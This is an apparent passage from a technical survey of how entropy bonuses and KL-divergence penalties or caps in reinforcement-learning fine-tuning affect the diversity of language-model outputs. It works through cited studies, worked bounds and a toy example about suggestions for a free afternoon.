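They divide the vocabulary into a "scaffold" of connectives and formatting tokens and a "content" set that contains everything else. Their main scaffold list has 71 connectives, plus formatting tokens. If s is the probability that the next token belongs to the scaffold, the token entropy is

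H = H(s) + s × H(connective) + (1 − s) × H(content)

Here H(s) is the uncertainty about whether the next token is a connective, H(connective) is the uncertainty about which connective it is if so, and H(content) is the uncertainty about which content token it is otherwise. For example, suppose a model writes a connective with probability 0.5, chooses evenly between "wait" and "so" when it does, and otherwise has only one possible continuation. The token entropy is 0.69 + 0.35 + 0 = 1.04 nats, and none of it is uncertainty about content.

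Papamichalis and Ruane measured the three parts by running each model over worked solutions to school mathematics problems and recording its predictions for the next token. The table gives each part's share of the average token entropy.

| Model | Whether to write a connective | Which connective | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.8% | 7.7% | 73.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.1% | 14.7% | 67.2% |
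| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 19.4% | 20.9% | 59.7% |

The last model was trained on the written reasoning of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. Connectives accounted for two fifths of its token entropy, and for a similar share, 38%, when it wrote its own solutions to the same kind of problem.

Connectives contribute even more to uncertainty at the positions with the highest entropy. Some training methods single out these positions because they treat them as the points where reasoning branches. Among the most uncertain 20% of positions, connectives were the main source of uncertainty 41% of the time for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 21% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and never for GPT-2. These shares depend on which words are counted as connectives, and all the models have at most 3 billion parameters.

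An obvious objection is that connectives steer reasoning. A model that writes "wait" may go back and find an error, while one that writes "thus" may carry on to a wrong answer. Papamichalis and Ruane accept this and build it into an upper bound on the entropy of the final answer:

H(answer) ≤ G + Λ + R

G is the sum, over all positions, of the uncertainty about whether to write a connective and the uncertainty about content. Λ, called leakage, measures how much the identity of earlier connectives affects what comes later, beyond what the rest of the text reveals. R is the uncertainty about the answer that remains for a reader who sees the whole text with every connective blanked out. It is zero if such a reader can always tell the answer.

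A simple case shows why the bound needs Λ. Suppose a model picks "wait" or "thus" with equal probability, then always answers 12 after "wait" and 7 after "thus". Only the choice of connective is random, so G is zero, but the answer still has an entropy of log 2, and Λ accounts for all of it.

Nobody has a method for estimating Λ in a real model, but Papamichalis and Ruane tested whether it is zero. In R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, knowing which connective the model had written reduced uncertainty about the next content token by 0.81 nats on average. Leakage therefore exists, and not all entropy in connectives is decorative. The measurement does not show that connectives change final answers, because different words follow "wait" and "thus" partly for grammatical reasons, and continuations that start differently can reach the same result.

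The bound is also only an upper limit, so a model that always gave the same answer would satisfy it. In its own solutions, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had an average token entropy of 0.56 nats, of which about 0.46 belongs to G. Over 500 tokens, G would be around 230 nats, enough for more answers than anyone could sample. The content part also doesn't measure meaning, since "total" and "sum" are both content tokens even when they mean the same thing. Papamichalis and Ruane say explicitly that they don't use "content" to make a claim about meaning.

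They also compared an ordinary entropy bonus with a bonus on content entropy alone. Final token entropy was 0.58 nats with no bonus, 0.61 with the ordinary bonus and 0.66 with the content bonus. The ordinary bonus may have raised entropy less because a model can earn it just by varying its connectives. The share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts was 40% with no bonus, 43% with the ordinary bonus and 38% with the content bonus, and these differences were well within the noise. This is weak evidence that the bonuses did not affect the range of solutions, because the models rarely solved a problem and most training steps gave them no reward signal.

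### Token entropy and answer entropy in trained models

In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared token entropy with the entropy of final answers in existing models trained with RLVR. They sampled 32 responses to each question in five mathematics benchmarks. For each response they averaged the token entropy over all positions, and for each question they computed the entropy of the 32 final answers. The table shows how each trained model differs from the reference model it started from, averaged over the benchmarks.

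| Trained model | Token entropy (nats) | Answer entropy (nats) | Accuracy | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 | 54.5% → 65.4% | 10,422 → 6,479 |
| DAPO-32B | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 | 43.0% → 61.3% | 1,426 → 4,989 |
| AceReason-7B | 0.37 → 0.23 | 0.75 → 0.50 | 69.2% → 75.2% | 7,745 → 6,995 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 0.37 → 0.16 | 0.75 → 0.54 | 69.2% → 74.7% | 7,745 → 10,096 |
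| AceReason-14B | 0.33 → 0.14 | 0.54 → 0.38 | 75.4% → 79.6% | 6,755 → 8,697 |

Answer entropy fell in every model, but token entropy rose in ProRL-1.5B and DAPO-32B and fell in the other three. AceReason-7B and Skywork-OR1-7B started from the same reference model, but Skywork ended with lower token entropy and higher answer entropy than AceReason on all five benchmarks.

Response length complicates the comparison, because sequence entropy is roughly average token entropy multiplied by average length. By this estimate, ProRL-1.5B's sequence entropy fell from about 4,600 nats to 3,400 because its responses became much shorter, so its results show only that average token entropy can be misleading. DAPO-32B illustrates the decomposition better. Its sequence entropy rose from about 260 nats to 1,400 while its answer entropy fell by more than half, which means its responses became far more varied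 as strings but gave less varied answers.

These results are limited evidence about diversity. Part of the fall in answer entropy may reflect fewer mistakes, because Wu and colleagues included wrong answers and unfinished responses in the calculation. They also did not measure whether the correct solutions used different methods.

Another of their tests is less open to this objection. They checked which questions a model could answer correctly at least once in several thousand attempts. ProRL-1.5B solved 36 questions that its reference model never solved, but failed on 163 that the reference model did solve. Some correct answers had become less likely even though average token entropy had risen.

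Wu and colleagues showed that token entropy and answer entropy can move in opposite directions. They compared finished models whose developers had used different training recipes, so their study does not show what an entropy bonus does by itself.

### Experiments that add a bonus

*DyJR* (2026) includes a more direct test, using a baseline of Qwen3-4B-Base trained on mathematics problems with GRPO and no KL penalty. Average accuracy over six benchmarks was 29.8% for the baseline, 29.7% with a standard token entropy bonus, and 30.3% with a bonus whose strength changed during training. The baseline figure is an average over three runs and each bonus figure comes from one run, so these differences are too small to interpret. The paper does not give the coefficient of the standard bonus, and a different value might have worked better.

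The method the paper is named after reached 34.1%. It stores correct solutions the model wrote in recent training steps and penalises the model if their probability changes too much. This protects specific alternatives known to work, whereas an entropy bonus rewards any kind of uncertainty.

The researchers also counted solution strategies. They drew 16 solutions to each of 50 problems, and a language model grouped the solutions by mathematical approach, ignoring differences in wording and order of calculation.

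| Model | Average number of strategies | Problems with at least two strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, before training | 2.6 | 78% |
| After GRPO | 1.3 | 12% |
| After DyJR | 2.2 | 58% |

In a second experiment, a model first learned five styles of reasoning for writing database queries, each with its own opening phrase. Before reinforcement learning, the model used all five styles across 32 samples for about 80% of questions. After GRPO, it used only one style for 95% of questions, whereas after DyJR it still used at least two for 89%.

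The experiment shows that GRPO can remove most of the variety in strategy and that a targeted penalty can preserve much of it. The researchers did not count strategies for the models trained with an entropy bonus, so for the bonus the experiment shows only that one setting did not improve accuracy.

### Why entropy can predict diversity without guaranteeing it

The strongest evidence in favour of token entropy comes from Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of three model families (Llama, Qwen and Gemma) on mathematics, coding, sentence completion and story writing. For each task, they drew 100 outputs from each model for each of 100 prompts. They measured diversity by the mean embedding distance between outputs, then used a regression to relate it to the average entropy per token,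 controlling for length, task, prompt and model family.

Higher token entropy was associated with greater embedding distance, and the relationship was almost three times as steep in fine-tuned models. An increase of one standard deviation in token entropy corresponded to an increase in the log-odds of the distance of 0.688 for base models and 2.011 for fine-tuned ones. The change in the distance itself depends on its starting value. From a distance of 0.20, the same increase in entropy would predict a distance of 0.33 for a base model and 0.65 for a fine-tuned one.

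Cheng and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models convert uncertainty into differences in meaning more efficiently than base models. This fits the decomposition, because if fine-tuning removed mostly wording entropy, more of the remaining entropy would be semantic. But the regression could also find a steeper slope for fine-tuned models if both kinds of model followed the same curve. Fine-tuned models had much lower token entropy, and embedding distance may rise quickly at low entropy and then level off. Cheng and colleagues report that their result held with other embedding models, diversity measures and forms of regression, which makes this explanation less likely but does not exclude it.

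Their results also show the difference between token entropy and sequence entropy. When Gemma wrote stories, fine-tuning cut the effective number of choices per token from 8.7 to 2.2, but sequence entropy rose from 692 to 892 nats because the fine-tuned model's stories were longer. At an average level of token entropy, fine-tuned models had lower embedding distance than base models.

The correlation is useful for monitoring. If token entropy falls sharply on a given kind of prompt, diversity of meaning has probably fallen too. But Cheng and colleagues call their findings descriptive, not causal, so the correlation doesn't show that raising entropy with a bonus would also raise diversity of meaning.

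Much of the correlation could come from differences between prompts and models. Open-ended prompts allow more meanings and more wordings than narrow questions do. Semantic entropy and wording entropy therefore rise and fall together across prompts, and their sum predicts each of them well. Controlling for task and prompt removes some of this effect, but models also differ in how much they vary both content and wording.

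An entropy bonus can break this link because it changes the policy on a fixed prompt and rewards entropy in wording and entropy in meaning equally. Training will tend to increase whichever kind lowers the task reward less. That is usually wording, since replacing a word with a synonym seldom makes an answer wrong. The invented figures below show how the correlation could survive even when the bonus fails to increase diversity of meaning.

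| Prompt | Semantic entropy | Wording entropy | Sequence entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capital of France | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Suggest something for a free afternoon, before training with a bonus | 1.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Suggest something for a free afternoon, after training with a bonus | 0.2 | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| Write a short story | 3.0 | 15.0 | 18.0 |

Across prompts, sequence entropy and semantic entropy have a perfect rank correlation both before and after training. On the free-afternoon prompt, however, sequence entropy rose by 2.2 nats during training while the effective number of meanings fell from 2.7 to 1.2.

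## What a limit on KL divergence guarantees

A KL limit is a hard cap: KL(π‖π₀) must stay below a set number of nats, whatever the reward. The divergence splits by meaning in the same way as sequence entropy. Let P₀(m) be the probability of meaning m under the reference model. For an output y that means m, the logarithm of π(y)/π₀(y) is the logarithm of P(m)/P₀(m) plus the logarithm of the same ratio for the wording, given m. Averaging over the policy's outputs gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

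KL(outputs) = KL(meanings) + KL(wording given meaning)

The last term is an average of KL divergences, one for each meaning, so it cannot be negative. Therefore

KL(meanings) ≤ KL(outputs)

This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which says that sorting or otherwise processing outcomes never increases the divergence between two distributions.

A cap on KL therefore protects diversity of meaning in a way that a floor on entropy does not. Each quantity is the sum of two non-negative parts, one for meaning and one for wording. A small KL requires both of its parts to be small, but sequence entropy can be high even when its meaning part is zero. Suppose the reference model chooses evenly among four meanings with 16 phrasings each. A policy that keeps only one meaning has a divergence of at least log 4, or 1.39 nats, however varied its wording.

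The inequality also holds for every meaning partition at once. A cap on the KL divergence between two distributions over stories limits how much their distributions of plots, lessons and opening lines can differ, even if nobody measures them.

### How far a cap lets probabilities move

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outcomes. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in textbooks such as *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), bounds it:

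total variation ≤ √(KL / 2)

With a cap of 0.02 nats, the probability of any set of meanings can change by at most 10 percentage points. At 2 nats the bound reaches 1, the maximum total variation, so it gives no information at that cap or above. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, √(1 − e^(−KL)), is tighter above 1.594 nats, as *On f-Divergences* (2018) notes. It never reaches 1, but it allows a shift of 93 points at 2 nats and 99.998 points at 10.

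For a single meaning there is an exact answer. Merging all the other meanings leaves two outcomes, "D" and "not D", and the divergence between these must also stay under the cap. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) uses the same reduction to yes-or-no events in its proofs. If a meaning has probability p under the reference model, its highest possible probability q under the policy satisfies

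q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = cap

The table applies this to the free-afternoon example, where the reference model suggests the museum (A) 60% of the time and calling a friend (D) 5% of the time. The last column gives the lowest effective number of meanings a policy under the cap can have, compared with 2.8 for the reference model.

| Cap (nats) | Largest shift by Pinsker (points) | Highest P(A) | Highest P(D) | Fewest effective meanings |
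|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 | 70% | 10% | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 81% | 17% | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 99.8% | 38% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 71 | 100% | 56% | 1.0 |
| 2 | no limit | 100% | 82% | 1.0 |
| 3 | no limit | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |

A cap of 0.1 nats guarantees a useful amount of diversity here, although a side objective that favoured D could still more than triple its probability. A cap of 0.5 nats guarantees almost none.

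### The price of complete collapse

If a policy always expresses one meaning with reference probability p, the divergence over meanings is ln(1/p). The wording term adds nothing if the policy phrases that meaning exactly as the reference model does. One way to build such a policy is to sample from the reference model and throw away every output with a different meaning. The minimum price of complete collapse is therefore

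ln(1/p)

This is 0.51 nats for A, 1.39 for B, 2.30 for C and 3.00 for D. A cap of 10 nats allows collapse onto any meaning with a reference probability above e⁻¹⁰ (about 0.000045), such as a suggestion the reference model makes once in 22,000 attempts.

The KL divergence needed to always recommend D does not depend on the length of the output. If the suggestions were 500-token essays, it would still be 3.00 nats, or 0.006 nats per token, and the essays could remain as varied in wording as the reference model's essays about D.

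A large divergence doesn't prove that meanings have collapsed, either. In this example, the divergence over meanings can't exceed 3.00 nats, the negative log of the rarest meaning's probability under the reference model. If a policy is 10 nats from the reference model, at least 7 of those nats come from wording, and possibly all 10 do.

### Divergences in practice

Best-of-n sampling gives a sense of scale for these numbers. It draws n outputs from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward, and many papers give its divergence from the reference model as

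ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives 0.6 nats for n = 4, 3.2 for n = 64 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples per answer.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is only an upper bound. In their example, the reference model produces two outcomes equally often and one has a higher reward. With n = 10, the worse outcome is selected with probability 1/1,024. The formula gives 1.40 nats, but the true divergence is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, for any n. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same upper bound from data-processing inequalities.

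The formula is nearly exact when every individual output is very unlikely and has a distinct reward, as with long texts scored by a reward model. When the reward depends only on meaning, the true KL divergence can be much lower. If the reward is 1 for D and 0 for everything else, best-of-64 produces D 96% of the time with a KL divergence of 2.7 nats.

Reinforcement learning often produces larger divergences than this. Ziegler and colleagues held some of their runs at a target of 8 nats, which is enough for a model to collapse onto a single meaning that had a probability of 0.0003 under the reference model. Per-token figures can make such divergences look small. An average of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 500 tokens.

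The per-token average also does not show where in a response the change occurs. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) compared models trained by reinforcement learning with their base models, position by position, on responses to mathematics problems. The divergence was largest near the start of the response and fell sharply afterwards. Training had shifted probability towards particular two-token openings. An opening can determine much of what follows. For example, a suggestion that begins with "Call" is probably not about a museum. A policy could therefore lose most of its variety of meaning in the first few tokens, then match the reference model for hundreds more.

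Developers commonly use KL as a cap by stopping a run when it reaches a target divergence, according to *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). In the paper's experiments with ordinary RLHF, the divergence overshot and then came back down, so this rule could stop a run too early.

However, people usually cap the divergence to guard against a faulty reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) treats the divergence as a budget for optimisation, beyond which performance on the true reward can level off or fall. A cap chosen for this purpose has no particular relation to ln(1/p) for the meanings that someone wants to keep.

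A cap tight enough to protect diversity of meaning would probably also sharply limit the reward gained in training. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) found that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF. If that relation held throughout, lowering a cap from 10 nats to 0.1 would remove nine tenths of the gain in reward.

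Some of the divergence in reinforcement learning appears to add little reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that reinforcement learning improved reward less than best-of-n sampling did for the same divergence. Two policies with the same divergence from the reference model can therefore have changed in quite different ways.

### Why nonzero probability does not prevent collapse

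*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* claims that KL and entropy terms prevent collapse, based on the form of the best policy under a KL penalty. That policy multiplies the reference probability of each action by exp(V/τ), where V is the action's expected reward and τ is the weight of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1. An exponential is always positive, so no action that the reference model allows drops to a probability of exactly zero.

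How close an action's probability can get to zero depends on τ, which the paper set to 0.01 in training. At that value, an advantage of 0.1 in expected reward multiplies an action's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and an advantage of 1 multiplies them by about 10⁴³. The paper also used an entropy bonus of the same weight, which reduces the second factor to about 10²¹. The paper notes after the proof that the policy concentrates on the best actions as τ approaches zero.

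Language models normally compute token probabilities with a function called softmax, which makes every probability positive with or without a KL penalty. A model trained on reward alone, with no KL or entropy term, would still give every possible output a nonzero probability, even if it gave the same answer in every sample anyone drew.

### What an average over prompts hides

So far the cap has applied to each prompt separately. Beirami and colleagues point out that, in practice, training uses the average KL divergence over a set of prompts. That average can be low even when the model's outputs collapse completely on some prompts.

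Suppose every prompt has the same four meanings with the same reference probabilities. A cap of 0.1 nats on the average divergence lets the policy always answer D on 3% of prompts, or always answer A on almost 20%, if it matches the reference model on the rest. In general, an average divergence of K allows a divergence of t or more on at most a fraction K/t of prompts. This limits the share of prompts that can collapse, but it doesn't protect any particular prompt, and a collapse may affect every user who sends one kind of prompt.

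### Reasoning that stops depending on the input

A policy's outputs can also stop depending on the prompt while staying varied for each prompt. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) call this template collapse in *RAGEN-2*. They trained language models, mainly Qwen2.5-3B, to act over several turns in tasks such as Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. During training, the models' reasoning drifted towards fluent text that would have suited almost any puzzle.

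This goes unnoticed because training logs record only the entropy within a prompt, which can stay high while the mutual information between prompt and reasoning falls to zero. The two are separate terms in the identity for pooled entropy.

Wang and colleagues estimated the mutual information by calculating the probability the model assigned to each passage of reasoning after each prompt in a batch. They counted a match when the prompt that produced the passage gave it the highest probability. With 64 prompts, reasoning that didn't depend on its prompt would match only 1.6% of the time.

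In their unfiltered runs, the match rate fell early, before the success rate did, while entropy remained high. Across runs, their best measure of input dependence had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy. In one comparison on Sokoban, the model with far more entropy had reasoning that depended less on the puzzle. Training only on the prompts whose rewards varied most gave an entropy of 1.47, a match rate of 89% and a success rate of 44%. Training on those whose rewards varied least gave an entropy of 5.31, a match rate of 47% and a success rate of 29%.

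Wang and colleagues attribute the drift to prompts on which all attempts receive similar rewards, where the KL and entropy terms outweigh the weak reward signal. To counter this, they train only on prompts with varied rewards, which raised the best success rate with PPO on Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9%.

The match rate reflects more than meaning, because a model could score well by copying the puzzle's layout into its first sentence and then reciting a template. Template collapse may therefore be more common than the match rate suggests.

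The paper also proves that a small KL divergence preserves input dependence. If the policy stays within ε nats of the reference model on every prompt, the mutual information can change by at most

2 [δ log(|X||Z| − 1) + h(δ)], where δ = √(ε/2)

Here |X| is the number of prompts, |Z| is the number of possible reasoning texts, and h(δ) is the entropy of two outcomes with probabilities δ and 1 − δ. The proof applies the chain rule to prompts and outputs together, then uses Pinsker's inequality and a bound on how fast entropy can change. It needs a limit only on the average divergence over prompts, so requiring the limit to hold for every prompt is stricter than necessary.

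Wang and colleagues describe the bound as qualitative because |Z| is so large. For example, with 64 prompts, the mutual information cannot exceed log 64, or 4.16 nats, but for 100-token texts in GPT-2's vocabulary, a divergence of 0.02 nats gives a much weaker bound of about 217 nats. The bound drops below 4.16 nats only when the divergence is under 0.000007 nats.

Grouping outputs by meaning first makes the theorem more useful. The divergence over meanings is no larger than the divergence over outputs, and |Z| becomes the number of meanings. With 64 prompts and four meanings, a divergence of 0.001 nats limits the change in mutual information to 0.46 nats, out of a maximum of 1.39.

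The experiments on KL penalties are less clear. In the results reported in the main text, varying the strength of the KL or entropy term changed entropy more than input dependence, and rarely produced high input dependence. In the results reported in an appendix, both terms kept input dependence stable, while it fell sharply in the unfiltered baseline. The two findings are compatible for KL, since staying near the reference model can preserve input dependence without increasing it. No such theorem covers the entropy bonus, so its apparent benefit in the appendix is harder to explain.

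### When training penalises something else

All these guarantees concern KL(π‖π₀) between whole outputs, but the code that is supposed to penalise this quantity often penalises a different one. Developers estimate the divergence from sampled outputs, usually in one of two ways. With r = π₀/π for a sampled token, the estimates are

K1 = −log r

K3 = r − 1 − log r

Both estimates average to the true KL divergence, because r averages to 1 over the policy's own samples. K3 is never negative and usually varies less. Developers can subtract either estimate from the reward, or add it to the loss and let the software differentiate it. These two methods have different effects, because differentiating an accurate estimate of the KL divergence does not necessarily give an accurate estimate of its gradient.

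Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, explain why. Changing the policy changes the estimate for each output and also changes which outputs the policy produces. Differentiating the estimate captures only the first effect. For K1, this leaves the gradient of log π, whose average is

Σ π × (∇π / π) = ∇ Σ π = 0

since probabilities always add up to 1. The supposed penalty contributes only noise. For K3, the average is the gradient of KL(π₀‖π), the divergence in the opposite direction, which leads to a different final policy when combined with a reward. (Tang and Munos call this direction "reverse", although most papers call it "forward".)

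In a whole output, an early token affects the contexts of later tokens and therefore the divergences at those tokens, but a loss computed token by token leaves out this effect. Tang and Munos show that differentiating K3 at each token does not give even a partial gradient of any KL divergence between whole outputs.

*A Comedy of Estimators* tested all four combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. "Collapse" in the table means a collapse in accuracy.

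| Estimate | Where it is applied | Average effect on the gradient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | The intended KL penalty | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | None | Unstable in many runs |
| K3 | Reward | A biased version of the penalty | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 | Loss | A penalty on KL(π₀‖π) for each token | Stable |

K1 in the reward also gave higher accuracy than K3 in the loss. With β = 0.05, the average relative improvement for Qwen was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain. For Llama, the improvements were 16% and 4%. The study did not measure diversity.

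Using K3 in the loss is nevertheless common because GRPO popularised it. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) states that this version has a biased gradient but uses it as a popular baseline. *iGRPO* (2026) also includes it.

The guarantees depend on the divergence that a policy ends up with, so they hold even if training used a wrong gradient. Either K1 or K3 estimates that divergence correctly when summed over all the tokens in each output and averaged over enough fresh outputs. The value of β in a configuration file is much less informative than this estimate, because even a large β applies no penalty on average when K1 is in the loss.

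The accidental switch to KL(π₀‖π) also allows the policy to collapse almost completely at realistic values, although this divergence becomes infinite if the policy drops a meaning entirely. If KL(π₀‖π) is 10 nats, the museum suggestion could fall from 60% to about two in 100 million.

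## What the best policy under a KL penalty looks like

A KL limit only sets how far a policy may move. Most developers instead use a KL penalty with weight β, and training balances divergence against reward. For any given reward and β, exactly one policy is best, and its formula gives the diversity of meaning that training would reach if it optimised the objective perfectly.

### The target distribution

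For one prompt, the objective is E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π₀). Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), both terms fit inside a single logarithm:

objective = −β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The quantities π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to 1. Dividing each by their total, Z, turns them into the target distribution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

objective = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

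The policy affects only the last term, which is zero when π equals the target distribution π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only best policy. *Advantage Matching* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by showing that the objective is strictly concave whenever β is above zero.

Z cancels when we compare two outputs:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂)] × exp[(r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β]

Under the best policy, the odds of one output over another are their odds under the reference model multiplied by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in their rewards and β is the weight on the KL penalty. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A β of 0.01 therefore means little without the scale of the rewards.

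The formula assumes that the penalty applies to whole outputs. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) recommends GRPO's token-level penalty for reasoning models, which write long outputs. The target distribution is an approximate guide for models trained that way.

### From outputs to meanings

Suppose the reward depends only on meaning. Every phrasing of a meaning then has its reference probability multiplied by the same factor, and adding up the phrasings gives

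P*(m) = P₀(m) exp(r(m)/β) / Z

The best policy changes how often each meaning appears, but within each meaning it keeps exactly the reference model's distribution of wordings. By the chain rule for KL, changing that distribution would add to the divergence without increasing the reward. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), a study of how RLVR loses solution strategies, derives a matching result that, under its assumptions, the KL divergence over outputs equals the KL divergence over strategies.

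An entropy bonus multiplies the weight of each meaning by its number of phrasings. A KL penalty has the advantage that a meaning with 1,000 phrasings gets no extra weight over one with 10 if the reference model expresses both equally often.

In the free-afternoon example, let the rewards be 0.80 for the museum (A), 0.75 for the park (B), and 0.70 each for cooking (C) and calling a friend (D).

| | Reference model | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
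|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) | 60% | 74% | 84% | 99.7% |
| P(B) | 25% | 19% | 13% | 0.3% |
| P(C) | 10% | 4.6% | 1.9% | 0.0008% |
| P(D) | 5% | 2.3% | 0.9% | 0.0004% |
| Effective number of meanings | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.02 |
| Average reward | 0.773 | 0.784 | 0.791 | 0.800 |

At β = 0.01, the best policy loses nearly all its diversity of meaning in exchange for an extra 0.027 of reward. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.49 nats, just under the 0.51 nats it would reach if it collapsed completely onto A.

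Real rewards usually depend on wording as well as meaning. The factor exp(r(m)/β) then becomes the average of exp(r(y)/β) over the reference model's phrasings of m, and the highest-scoring phrasings dominate that average when β is small. Suppose every phrasing of one meaning has a reward of 0.70, while half the phrasings of another score 0.65 and half score 0.75. The average rewards are equal, but at β = 0.01 the target distribution multiplies the reference model's odds of the second meaning over the first by 74. A reward model that scores some meanings less consistently than others can therefore reduce diversity even if every meaning has the same average reward.

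### Unequal rewards

GX-Chen and colleagues call the target distribution "multimodal" if all high-reward outputs have a high probability, and they use the ratio formula to examine when this happens.

If two outputs are equally likely under the reference model, the best policy makes the one with higher reward exp(Δr/β) times as likely as the other, where Δr is the difference in reward. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common choice, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better output about 2.7 × 10⁴³ times as likely. Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of the same weight would give the same ratio.

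They checked this on a toy policy that chooses among 100 tokens. With a small β, training put almost all the probability on the token with the highest reward. With a large β, the policy covered the good tokens better but also chose bad ones more often.

When the better output is also the rarer one, the reward and the reference model pull in opposite directions. The two outputs are equally likely in the target at one value of β:

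β = (r₂ − r₁) / (log π₀(y₁) − log π₀(y₂))

In one of the paper's simulations, the reward had two peaks, of 0.75 and 1.0, with log reference probabilities of about −4.05 and −5.95. The formula predicts that the two peaks are equally likely under the best policy when β is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. As predicted, the trained policy favoured the peak with the higher reference probability at β = 0.15 and the one with the higher reward at β = 0.10.

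The range of β that keeps both meanings can be narrow. If calling a friend had a reward of 0.85 in the free-afternoon example, it would be as likely as the museum at β = 0.020. Their probabilities would be within a factor of two of each other only for β between about 0.016 and 0.028. Each pair of meanings has its own range, so a single β may not suit every pair, let alone every prompt.

### Equal rewards

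RLVR usually gives every correct answer the same reward. The exponential factor is then 1, so two correct answers have the same probability ratio in the target as under the reference model, whatever the value of β. In another toy experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues, one correct answer was 15 times as likely as another both before and after training.

Lowering β therefore removes wrong answers without making a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one. If a checker accepted C and D and rejected A and B, the target at β = 0.05 would be two thirds C and one third D, in the same ratio as before. The effective number of meanings would fall from 2.8 to 1.9 because the wrong answers had gone.

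The title *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* is too strong when rewards are equal. If all four suggestions earned the same reward, the best policy at any β would be the reference model, which has 2.8 effective meanings. Only the penalty would make it better than a policy that always suggested the museum, since both would earn the same reward.

GX-Chen and colleagues state that equal rewards lead to a single peak, provided that the reference model gives the correct answers vastly different probabilities. This is nearly always true of whole outputs, since two phrasings of one sentence can easily differ in probability by a factor of a million. It may not be true of meanings, because the probability of a meaning is a sum over all its phrasings. Whether an equal-reward target is narrow in meaning therefore depends on how narrow the reference model already was.

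For unequal rewards and a small β, the title is accurate. The target collapses even if the reference model is perfectly even.

### Why forward KL does not secure coverage

Forward KL looks like an obvious fix because of its mass-covering reputation. With a forward-KL penalty, the objective is E[r(y)] − β KL(π₀‖π). At the best policy, moving a little probability from one output to another must leave the objective unchanged. This requires r(y) + β π₀(y)/π(y) to have the same value, Λ, for every output. Rearranging gives the target:

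π*(y) = β π₀(y) / (Λ − r(y))

Λ is a constant slightly above the highest reward, set so that the probabilities add up to 1. When the reward depends only on meaning, the same formula holds for meanings, with P₀(m) in place of π₀(y).

When two outputs have equal rewards, their denominators are equal, so forward KL also preserves their reference ratio. When rewards differ, the best policy still concentrates on the best answer as β shrinks, but more slowly than under reverse KL. The share of a worse meaning falls roughly in proportion to β, rather than exponentially in 1/β. The table gives the effective number of meanings in the free-afternoon example, with the same four rewards as before.

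| β | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.01 | 1.02 | 1.30 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.04 |

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* also finds that changing the divergence is not enough, because forward KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, both fail when one strategy's reward is too high.

This is compatible with the RLVR experiment in *The Choice of Divergence*, where only the forward-KL term kept several styles of solution. If all correct solutions earned the same reward, both target policies had the same probability ratios among those solutions, so the difference in styles would have to come from how training approached the target.

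Forward KL got its reputation from a different problem, fitting a policy to a fixed distribution. GX-Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a two-peaked distribution. A single bell curve fitted with reverse KL covers one peak, while one fitted with forward KL spreads over both. But a flexible policy reproduces both peaks with either divergence, because each is zero only when the policy matches the distribution exactly.

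They also prove that adding a forward-KL penalty to a reward is not this kind of fitting. Except in trivial cases, the gradient of the penalised objective is not the gradient of forward KL to any fixed distribution. To minimise forward KL to the target π*, a developer would have to train the policy to imitate samples from π*, which are hard to obtain.

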